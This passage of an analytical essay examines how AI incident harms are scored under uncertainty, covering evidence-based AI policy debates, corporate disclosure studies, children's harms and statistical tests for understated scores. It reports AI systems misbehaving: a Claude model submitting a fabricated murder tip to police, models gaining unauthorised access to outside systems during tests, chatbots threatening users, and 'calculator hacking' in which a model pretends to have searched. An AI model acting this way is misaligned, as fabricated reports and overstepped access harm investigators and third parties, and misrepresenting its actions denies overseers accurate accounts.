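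If a scale must give a single score, someone still has to choose which way it leans. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, uses the term "epistemic risk misalignment" for cases in which scientists settle uncertain choices by values that their audiences don't share. Schroeder proposes using democratic procedures to choose the values behind scientific standards. New York's legislature did something similar when it chose "reasonable belief" as the standard for reporting AI incidents. But people who disagree with the majority's values would have less reason to rely on the resulting scores, which gives John's approach an advantage. His approach, however, needs a way to leave a question open, which a single-score scale doesn't have.

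Such a scale should at least publish its rule as a probability. A database could tell raters to enter the higher level whenever it has at least a 25% chance of being correct. Under that rule, the incident with a 40% chance of being level 4 would receive a 4. Readers would then know that the database treats an understated harm as three times as bad as an overstated one, and anyone who disagreed could adjust for it. Raters told only to "be conservative" have no such number, so two careful raters could follow the instruction and still enter different scores.

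### Evidence before policy, or policy to get evidence

Lawmakers have had a similar argument about AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had urged him to reject it, arguing there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, took a more careful position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, they should have strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They also wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

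The cost-of-error rule partly supports them, because a more costly policy should require a higher probability of harm. Suppose that banning a type of model would cost $1 billion if the danger were imaginary, while failing to ban it would cost a net $4 billion if the danger were real. A government should impose the ban only if the danger is more than 20% likely. At 10%, it should not, even though leaving the model legal carries an expected loss of $400 million.

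Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of proof can block the measures that would produce the proof. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to go ahead with process rules.

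In the same example, suppose a duty to report incidents would cost $10 million and, if the danger is real, would have a one-in-ten chance of revealing it in time for a ban. The expected saving is 10% × 10% × $4 billion, or $40 million, which is four times the cost. The government can therefore have ample evidence for a reporting rule even when it has too little for a ban.

Casper and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that the evidence will emerge without such rules. Companies choose what to publish, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers can easily notice when a model insults a group of people, but may miss subtler bias in how it describes them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. If nobody is collecting the evidence, a government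 gains nothing by waiting for it.

They propose 15 measures to produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. They dismiss the burden of these measures somewhat too quickly. They call the burden of registration practically negligible, which is plausible, but an independent risk assessment takes far more work than filling in a form. They also point out that leading developers have already promised to do many of these things, but this helps their case only if other developers of advanced models could afford them too. The FDA's experience with uninformative safety reports also shows that a badly designed reporting duty can produce many documents but little evidence.

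The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. After his veto, Newsom asked Li and two colleagues to lead a study, and five of the 17 researchers from the 2024 article worked on it. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts predictions, simulations and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with observed harms. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. The report still emphasizes marginal risk and takes no position on any particular bill, but it recommends several of the measures that Casper and colleagues wanted, including whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

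They also gave a historical reason not to wait too long. In 1988 a graduate student released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that was meant to count the computers on the internet. It compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned of such weaknesses for years, but governments mostly responded to individual incidents. By the time the internet became commercial, its basic design was very hard to change. One example can't establish that early rules are usually better, and early rules for the internet might have had drawbacks. But it illustrates how a problem can become harder to fix while people wait for proof.

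Bommasani, Singer and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI could leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent. Rules that produce evidence partly resolve the dilemma, because a government can adopt them before deciding on more drastic measures. But the evidence may still come too late, as Anthropic found when newer models appeared before laboratory trials of the old ones had finished.

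Incident reporting can also reduce the uncertainty only if developers report uncertain incidents. If developers' lower-bound scores keep these incidents below the reporting threshold, officials could cite the lack of reports as evidence that stronger rules are unnecessary.

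## Who gains and who loses when uncertain harms are scored low

A developer whose incidents stay below a reporting threshold benefits from low scores even if it had no part in choosing them. If the supplier of the housing-benefit software must pay $2,000 for each recorded victim, it pays $180,000 less under the auditor's figure of ten than under the caseworker's guess of 100.

Benefiting from low scores is therefore weak evidence of a motive. It does help predict who will defend the scoring convention, since those who gain from it have little reason to look for its faults. The people who lose from low scores often cannot change them.

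### Companies and the harms they pay for

A low score can reduce the legal duties of developers and the companies that deploy their systems, and weaken claims for compensation against them. Outsiders can rarely observe this, but the November 2026 study by Allmendinger and colleagues examines something close to it, the AI harms that companies mention to their investors. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of both.

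Half of the 1,901 incidents for which there were company filings from both before and after the incident involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed the first type of risk both before and after the incident, but never disclosed the second.

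The gap has narrowed for some harms but not for others:

| Kind of harm | Share never disclosed, earlier incidents | Share never disclosed, recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, errors and attacks | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Harm to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

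Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies mention a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but when a whole country's news gets worse, hardly anyone has a claim. Chance does not explain the pattern. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, companies appeared to have warned in advance of 29% of the harms in the last row, compared with 1% in the real data.

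Some of the improvement may be only a change in wording. Almost half of the valid matches depend on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. When an incident followed a warning, companies usually left the warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The researchers could not see what each incident cost the company, so they could not tell whether an undisclosed harm cost nothing or the company left out a real cost. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. But the results suggest how low scores could help a company. If regulators use severity scores to decide whom to fine, a low score makes a fine less likely, which gives the company less reason to warn investors.

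Companies do not always gain by staying silent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk behind it. A company that records its harms at the minimum may therefore see its share price fall further when the larger number comes out.

### Regulators, users and researchers

Low scores save regulators work. A regulator might want to avoid something like the FDA's thousands of uninformative drug reports. Company filings are another example. Before the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies that disclosed such risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. Afterwards, companies disclosed the risks whether or not they were especially exposed, so the warnings became less informative.

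A regulator that receives only the best-documented cases can investigate each one properly. But it may miss a pattern that would have been obvious from a hundred doubtful reports, and a short list of cases makes it harder to ask for more staff.

Users can gain because companies release products sooner and with fewer restrictions. For instance, Anthropic's biology filters interrupted people with ordinary questions about symptoms until the company relaxed the filters. If a suspected danger turns out not to exist, these people lost out for as long as the restrictions lasted. But users may be among those harmed if the danger is real, as with people who ask a chatbot for help in a crisis.

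Sometimes the users gain and other people suffer all the harm. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then spread through messaging groups. Because the girls had never used the app, an assessment based on what customers thought of it would have left out everyone it harmed.

Researchers and safety advocates gain a figure that is hard to dispute. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a risk as disclosed even if the company had mentioned it only in general terms, which favours the companies. Anyone who still thinks the test was too strict can use their most lenient count, which leaves 26% of incidents undisclosed. Advocates can therefore more easily defend the claim that at least a quarter of incidents were undisclosed than the claim that half were.

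That is a legitimate use of a lower bound, and it can persuade a hostile reader. It can also hurt the advocate's cause. If later articles repeat the number without "at least", opponents of regulation can cite a safety group as their source for saying that the problem is small.

### Harms that never become a news story

People lose most when their injuries develop slowly, in private or in places few journalists cover. Children are often in this position. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

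After a pilot round, two members of the team coded each remaining incident independently and then resolved their disagreements. For each one, they recorded one harm to an individual child, one wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved. Harm to children's dignity and identity was the most common individual harm (475 incidents), followed by psychological harm (409).

Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues explicitly warn against using these counts to rank the harms. A fake nude image is a discrete incident that a parent can take to a school, a reporter or the police, while a child may spend more and more of each evening talking to a chatbot without anything reportable ever happening.

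Their list of possible harms also includes "anxiety / distress", but they assigned none of the 1,331 incidents to it. That doesn't mean AI has never made a child anxious. Some such cases are probably among the 36 under a similar label, "emotional distress", and others may have been recorded under a more visible harm because each incident could have only one label.

A 14-year-old died after forming a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months. Jiao and colleagues recorded the individual harm as loss of life, surely the most important fact about the case, so his months of dependence add nothing to the count of psychological harm. If another child becomes just as dependent but survives, the database will probably have no entry for that child.

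These counts have other limits. Before discussion, the coders agreed well enough to support only tentative conclusions about the type of harm, and they agreed less about the type of failure. The sources are mostly in English, and several incidents may involve the same product. Every account came from an adult institution, such as a newspaper, court, regulator or company, and none came from a child. For 112 incidents, the reports did not contain enough detail to identify any harm to an individual, so those incidents are left out of the individual totals. That is reasonable as long as they are not treated as harmless.

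Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. If publicity makes companies more careful, people whose harms go unrecorded lose that protection as well as any compensation.

### Companies that look for their own failures

A company that measures its harms carefully can look more dangerous than one that doesn't. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Staff found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

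Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the count of three incidents was too low because the search had missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that automated checks flagged and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

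Suppose two developers each have ten harmful incidents. One searches hard and finds eight, while the other searches little and finds one. If a database counts undiscovered incidents as zero, the first developer appears eight times as dangerous as the second. A journalist comparing the two would be reporting a difference that exists only because the first developer searched harder, and the second learns that searching less makes it look safer.

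Candour may earn a company some trust, which would offset part of this penalty. But customers and regulators can reward candour only if they know how hard each company searched. Anthropic published the size of its search along with its count of four incidents, so readers can at least tell that this count is not comparable to another company's silence.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

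Even a company that looks for incidents and publishes them has to judge how serious they were. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. It had seen nobody, and the website contained no description of the killer.

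Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. The police first heard of it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

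Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some involving government websites, and concludes that those found so far had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They added, in a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

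Both judgements can be right because they concern different things. Anthropic was rating the harm done across a group of incidents, and the harm from the Philadelphia tip was very small because no detective acted on it. The police were objecting to how long the error had gone unnoticed and unreported. During those 81 days, only a spam filter kept the tip from investigators, and Anthropic could not take credit for the filter. If the tip had got through, officers might have spent days looking for a person who did not exist, or questioned somebody who happened to live on that street.

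A safety engineer would therefore want two scores, a low one for the realised harm and a higher one for the potential harm. The delay needs a separate entry because it reflects the company's monitoring rather than the harm. A single rating of "minimal" leaves out most of what concerned the police.

It is not obvious who should give these scores. The developer has the logs and knows what the model did, how often and under what instructions, but it also has an interest in how the harm is scored. The police know how much work a false tip can cause, but they have their own reputation to protect and cannot see whether the same model sent false information elsewhere. The victim's family might have a view that neither the developer nor the police would think to record.

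Ideally, the developer would supply the facts, the people affected would describe the consequences, and somebody with no stake in the result would set the score. That person would need access to the evidence, which is often hard to get. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names most readers cannot check whether "minimal" is accurate. In the Philadelphia case, readers can form their own view because the police spoke publicly.

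*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure. This requirement should help outsiders learn the facts, but it would not by itself give them the job of rating severity.

### Leaning low without being paid to

An independent assessor might still favour low scores. Brysse and colleagues, who described climate scientists as "erring on the side of least drama", suggested that the tendency came from qualities scientists admire, including restraint, objectivity, scepticism and moderation, rather than from money. Even when it proves just as wrong, a modest forecast sounds more professional than a dramatic one, which can make its author look emotional or eager for attention. Critics also regularly accused climate scientists of alarmism, which gave the scientists another reason to avoid the higher figure.

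People who rate AI incidents could feel the same pressure. Suppose colleagues question 30% of "severe" ratings but only 2% of "negligible" ones. A rater who is unsure about an incident would then be less likely to have to defend a "negligible" rating. Raters would learn this from experience, even if nobody bribed them or expressed a preference.

Group decisions can add to the effect. If five raters privately favour scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, their median is 3. But if they publish only what all five consider firmly established, the score will be 2. Four of the five will then have signed a score below their own estimate, though each can truthfully say that the group was careful.

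This explanation is plausible for AI, but researchers have yet to test it on incident raters. Brysse and colleagues studied climate science and suggested the professional norms as possible causes, but did not measure how much each contributed. They also found that some predictions had been too high. The thesis is therefore a reason to check AI scores for bias, but not to assume that every low score is biased.

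In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies published an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers stating that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes and promising to pay for more research. Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, described the strategy in an internal memo in 1969. "Doubt is our product," it wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the major companies had for decades deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

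A careful epidemiologist in 1954 might also have said that the evidence fell short of proof. But the companies wanted the question to stay open whatever the research found, because uncertainty helped them sell cigarettes. The memo is strong evidence of that purpose, which no one could have established from the companies' profits alone.

Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so a company can leave out a harm to the public without trying to mislead anyone. The omissions in the AI disclosure study therefore don't by themselves show an intent to mislead. Accusing an AI company of manufacturing doubt requires more than proof that the company gained from that doubt.

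### Who gains from high scores

High scores also benefit some people, such as those suing AI companies, who would rather cite an incident rated "severe" than one rated "minor". Settlements can be large. Meta, for example, paid $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case over face recognition on Facebook. Lawyers who take a share of such settlements have a financial interest in higher ratings, even when their clients' injuries are real.

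Companies that sell safety products gain customers. Jiao and colleagues recommend turning companion-style features off by default for children and using reliable age checks instead of asking users how old they are. If lawmakers agree, firms that verify ages will have a much larger market. That does not make the recommendation wrong, and public research grants, not age-checking firms, paid for the study. But if a firm that sells age checks made a similar recommendation, its method of counting incidents would deserve a closer look.

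Campaigners compete for attention, and "up to 1,000 families" makes a better headline than "at least ten" and may bring in more donations. Many campaigners sincerely believe the higher number, and many engineers at AI companies believe the lower one just as sincerely. A campaign group has less to lose from an overestimate than from being ignored, so it may check an alarming figure less carefully than a reassuring one.

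Large, established companies can gain when high scores lead to expensive rules. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half of its revenue. The start-up may have to close or sell itself to the larger company. This argument applies less to laws that cover only the developers of the most advanced models, since few small companies can afford to train one.

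A company can also want low scores for its own incidents and high ones for its competitors'. A developer that keeps its models on its own servers might argue that its failures did little measurable harm, while insisting that regulators assume the worst about models anyone can download. Each position can sound responsible on its own, so an assessor should ask the company to apply the same rule to both.

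## How to tell caution from systematic understatement

To find out whether scores are too low, someone has to compare many past scores with what investigators learned later, because knowing who gains from a low score does not settle the question. The auditor's count of ten victims might turn out to be right, but checking ten or twenty similar cases would better show whether she habitually records too few.

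### Checking bounds against the truth

Others can check an assessor's 5% lower bounds, because the true figure should fall below the bound about one time in 20. Suppose an office has published 100 such bounds on the number of people harmed, and investigators later establish the true numbers. About five should be below their bounds. If 20 are, the office set its bounds too high. If none are, it almost certainly set them too low, because correctly set, independent bounds would give that result only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

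A short record can't support that conclusion. With 20 honest bounds, the chance that none will be too high is 36%, and it takes 59 bounds for that chance to fall below 5%. The test also doesn't apply to recorded minimums, such as the ten successful appeals, because they should never be too high.

Checking the upper bounds as well helps to identify the fault. If the truth is below 15 of the 100 lower bounds and above 15 of the upper ones, the office's intervals are too narrow. Psychologists have often found that people give ranges that are too narrow, although Charles Manski (2019) notes in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that some researchers think the result depends on how the question is worded. If the truth is never below the lower bound but exceeds the upper one 25 times, the office is understating harm.

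Investigators usually establish how much harm an incident caused only if it led to a lawsuit or an inquiry, and many such incidents will be worse than they first looked. An office that checked its scores against only these cases could appear to score too low even if it had no bias. It should instead pick incidents at random, including some it rated "negligible", and pay someone to investigate them thoroughly.

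### Checking which way revisions go

An easier test compares first estimates with later ones. If an assessor has used all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict whether new evidence will raise or lower the estimate. Suppose an office has revised 20 scores and raised 16 of them. Without bias, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

The test for understatement depends on the kind of estimate. A median should rise about as often as it falls, but a mean need not. On the log-normal curve for the housing case, the median is 100 people and the mean about 200. A statistician who honestly reports the mean has about a 72% chance of having to lower it once the true number is known, but the rarer increases will tend to be larger. The test for means is therefore whether revisions average zero. A recorded minimum normally only rises, so increases in an "at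 least" figure are not evidence of bias.

Someone also has to keep the old figures. US government statisticians estimate national output a month after each quarter and revise the estimate for years, and two Federal Reserve Banks keep the earlier versions. According to an economist whom Manski cites, researchers had assumed that the revisions were small and random until they studied those records. Researchers can't check an incident database in the same way if it overwrites its scores.

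### Six cuts in the level for lead

US health officials have used a series of blood lead levels to decide which children need attention. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, list them in micrograms per decilitre:

| Year | Level | Cut from the previous level | What officials called it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 60 | – | No label given |
| 1970 | 40 | 33% | Undue or increased absorption |
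| 1975 | 30 | 25% | Undue or increased absorption |
| 1985 | 25 | 17% | Elevated level |
| 1991 | 10 | 60% | Level of concern |
| 2012 | 5 | 50% | Reference value |
| 2021 | 3.5 | 30% | Reference value |

Each cut to the level makes a smaller amount of lead a reason to act, so it looks like an upward revision of the danger. If cuts and increases were equally likely, six changes in the same direction would occur only about one time in 32. But the numbers do not all measure the same thing, as the changing labels suggest.

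Some cuts followed new evidence. Ruckart and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) write that officials revised the levels because of new clinical and scientific findings and better laboratory methods. By 2012 a CDC advisory committee had evidence that levels below 10 could affect children's nervous, cardiovascular, immune and hormone systems. A child who measured 8 in 2000 was below the level of concern, but researchers now know of no safe level.

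The 2012 committee also changed the policy, recommending a level that only 2.5% of children aged one to five would exceed. Officials would recalculate it every four years from national surveys. Ruckart and colleagues stress that the level is "not a health-based standard or a toxicity threshold".

The 2021 cut came from applying the same rule to newer surveys. Children's average lead level had fallen from 15.2 in the late 1970s to 0.83 in 2011–16, so the reference level would have fallen even without new studies of lead's effects on children.

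A revision test should leave out the 2021 cut and treat the 2012 cut as only partly a response to evidence. That leaves four earlier cuts, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Better laboratory methods may also explain part of those cuts. The count is therefore weak evidence of systematic understatement, but researchers later found harm below 10, which is good evidence that the 1991 level and those before it gave too much reassurance. The average child of the late 1970s was well below 30, the level officials used then, but above 10, the level they adopted in 1991.

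A limit set at the lowest level where studies have shown harm will tend to keep falling, because better studies can detect harm at lower levels. Officials can openly choose such a limit, but they shouldn't present it as their best estimate of where harm begins.

### A revision in the other direction

The US government listed saccharin in 1981 as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people, because it had given rats bladder tumours. It removed saccharin from the list in 2000. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Substances Delisted from the Report on Carcinogens*, the tumours depended on conditions in rats' urine that scientists would not expect in people, including crystals that damage the bladder lining. Studies of people found no clear link with bladder cancer, but they could not exclude a small risk for some groups, such as heavy users of sweeteners.

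The director of the institute behind the U.S. list of carcinogens still called the 1981 decision to list saccharin a "prudent, protective step" when it was removed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. He could be right even though the government had probably overestimated the danger, since it had to act on the evidence it had at the time. The removal was also disputed. An advisory board voted 4–3 against it in 1997, according to *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, a statement from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposed the removal.

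The government has taken nine substances off the list. It dropped three because no US residents were exposed to them. Like the 2021 cut for lead, those removals aren't evidence of how toxic the substances are. It dropped the other six at least partly because its view of the evidence had changed. But a list of removals contains only downward revisions, so it can't show that the government usually overestimates cancer risks, and the history of lead can't show the opposite. A fair test would follow every substance that officials assessed in a given year, including those they decided not to list.

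The people who request reviews can also affect the direction of revisions. An industry group, the Calorie Control Council, asked the government to remove saccharin, and manufacturers asked it to remove ethyl acrylate, a chemical used to make paints. If AI companies appealed against high scores but the people harmed didn't know they could appeal against low ones, most revisions would be downward even if the original scores were too low on average. A database could avoid this by reopening a random share of its scores each year.

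### Ten incidents under three rules

For new incidents, nobody may know the truth for years, but an assessor can still find out how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a regulator investigates any incident that harmed at least 50 people. These ten invented incidents have low, central and high estimates of the number harmed:

| Incident | Low | Central | High | Rules that lead to an investigation |
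|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll error | 2 | 4 | 8 | None |
| Wrong medical advice | 5 | 20 | 80 | High |
| Benefit screening fault | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Central and high |
| Hospital triage fault | 60 | 75 | 94 | All three |
| Exam grading fault | 200 | 220 | 242 | All three |
| Fake-image app | 15 | 60 | 240 | Central and high |
| Delivery robot collision | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Dependence on a chatbot | 4 | 40 | 400 | High |
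| Biased loan scoring | 30 | 90 | 270 | Central and high |
| Translation error | 6 | 12 | 24 | None |

The regulator would investigate two of the ten incidents under the low rule, five under the central rule and seven under the high rule, so the choice of rule affects five decisions. Both incidents it would investigate under the low rule happened in institutions that keep good records. Under that rule, it would ignore the fake-image app and the chatbot, where much of the harm is private.

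The result also depends on the threshold. If the regulator investigated any incident that harmed at least five people, the choice of rule would matter only for the payroll error and the chatbot, and there would be no point in arguing about the other eight.

Rescoring can identify the cases worth investigating further, but it can't determine which rule is most accurate. If the low and high figures mark the 95% ranges of log-normal curves, the regulator should expect about three of the five disputed incidents to have harmed more than 50 people. Investigating many such cases would show that the central estimates are too high if far fewer incidents than expected passed 50, or too low if far more did.

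### The nearest test of an AI assessment

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with what the models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. They used the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules to forecast how often the newer model would break them in actual use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, but they tested the method on earlier models after the fact.

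The researchers measured the size of each error but not its direction, so a forecast of half the true rate counted the same as a forecast of double that rate. Their published rates for nine kinds of disallowed content show the direction. Across three models, 18 of the 27 forecasts were too low, eight were too high and one was correct. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 13. The forecasts were not independent, so this is only weak evidence of a tendency to underestimate.

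The forecasts for harassment were more consistent. For every 100,000 replies, the method predicted 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 cases for the three models, but the actual rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. Each forecast was a little over half the actual rate. If OpenAI had adjusted the third forecast for the first two errors, it would have predicted about 68, which is much closer to the actual 63.4.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and engineers may be able to fix those differences.

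The same AI graders judged the replies before and after release, so the study could miss errors they made both times. If they missed half of all harassment each time, the forecasts could look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates were both half the true rate. The researchers also measured how often a model misbehaved, but not how much harm followed.

No published study appears to have compared severity scores for AI incidents with the harm investigators later established. In its validation study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative used scores agreed on by two reviewers as the benchmark, so it could not test whether those scores were too low. The claim that AI incident scores are systematically too low is plausible but untested.

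### Keeping missing cases visible

Assessors can make these tests easier by recording what they don't know. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable. A form could have separate codes for "investigated and found no harm", "investigated but could not tell" and "did not investigate". Any total should then come with the number of cases under each code and the rule for handling them. The evidence tiers and abstention rule that Mengesha and colleagues use for population estimates serve a similar purpose.

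With those counts, a reader can work out the range of possible harm rates. Suppose another city uses the same housing software and checks 100 randomly chosen rejections. It has files for only 60 of them, and six of those 60 people should have received help. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains a method that requires no assumption about the missing files. The overall rate of wrongful rejection is

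(rate in the files found × share found) + (rate in the missing files × share missing).

The available files make up 60% of the total and have a rate of 10%, so they contribute 6 percentage points to the overall rate. The rate in the missing 40% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so those files contribute between 0 and 40 points. The overall rate is therefore between 6% and 46%.

The width of this range equals the share of missing cases, so checking 10,000 rejections would not narrow it if the city still had files for only 60% of them. Narrowing it requires finding more of the files or making an assumption about the missing ones. The earlier range of 41% to 85% for incidents that caused harm comes from the same calculation.

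An assessor who reports the 10% found in the surviving files assumes that the missing files resemble them. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski argues that it is rarely believable outside well-run experiments. The assumption would fail if, for example, people who moved often were more likely both to have their files lost and to be wrongly rejected.

Some people object that such ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a related method in 1954, but later played it down for that reason. Manski replies that a wide range reflects real ignorance, and that assessors can narrow it by openly adding assumptions. If caseworkers have good reason to think 5% to 30% of the missing rejections were wrong, the overall range shrinks to between 8% and 18%. Anyone who rejects that assumption can use the wider range.

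Combining sources can also narrow a range. In one of Manski's examples, incomplete records put patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70% with one doctor, 20% to 60% with a second and 50% to 100% with a third. If the true chance is the same with all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. The lower limit comes from the third doctor's range, even though that range is the widest.

Publishing only the range can hide useful evidence. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two data sets can give the same range even though only one contains strong evidence of an effect in a particular group. The city should therefore publish both the 10% found in the surviving files and the range of 6% to 46%.

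### When officials need one number

An economist once told Manski that consultants can't give a client a range because the client needs a single figure. Some decisions do require one. The US government, for example, must settle on one population figure for each state before dividing up the seats in the House of Representatives. But officials can use an agreed figure without pretending it is exact. Manski suggests that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost, could publish low and high figures alongside its usual one. He also finds little evidence that people in general can't cope with uncertainty.

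A range may be enough for officials, who often need a decision rather than an exact number. With the costs from the first housing case, a city should reopen a rejected application if the rejection has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Ignoring sampling error, the second city's rate of wrong rejections is at least 6%, so it should reopen the remaining applications whatever the missing files contain.

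If the city needed a chance above 20%, the range would not settle whether to reopen the files. Manski recommends a rule called *minimax regret*, which limits how much worse a choice could turn out than the best one available. If a needless review costs $100 and missing a mistake costs $400, the threshold is 20%. Reopening everything would cost $70 per file more than doing nothing if the true rate were 6%. Reopening nothing would cost $130 per file more than acting if the rate were 46%. Reopening a random 65% of the files would limit the avoidable cost to $45.50 per file in either case. The city would also learn how common the mistakes were before deciding about the rest.

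When a decision requires a single number, the assessor should supply a best estimate and the official should add any safety margin. Suppose an assessor thinks a fault harmed 60 people, and an official wants to prepare for three times the estimate. Given the best estimate of 60, the official will plan for 180. But if the assessor has already divided the estimate by three to be "conservative", the official will receive 20, triple it and plan for 60, wrongly believing that this includes a threefold margin.

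Keeping the two numbers separate also lets others check the assessor's work. If the city publishes an estimate of 60 and a margin of three, and later plans for 360, anyone can see whether the estimate doubled or the official chose a larger margin. The history of lead levels is hard to interpret partly because officials published one number that could change for either reason.
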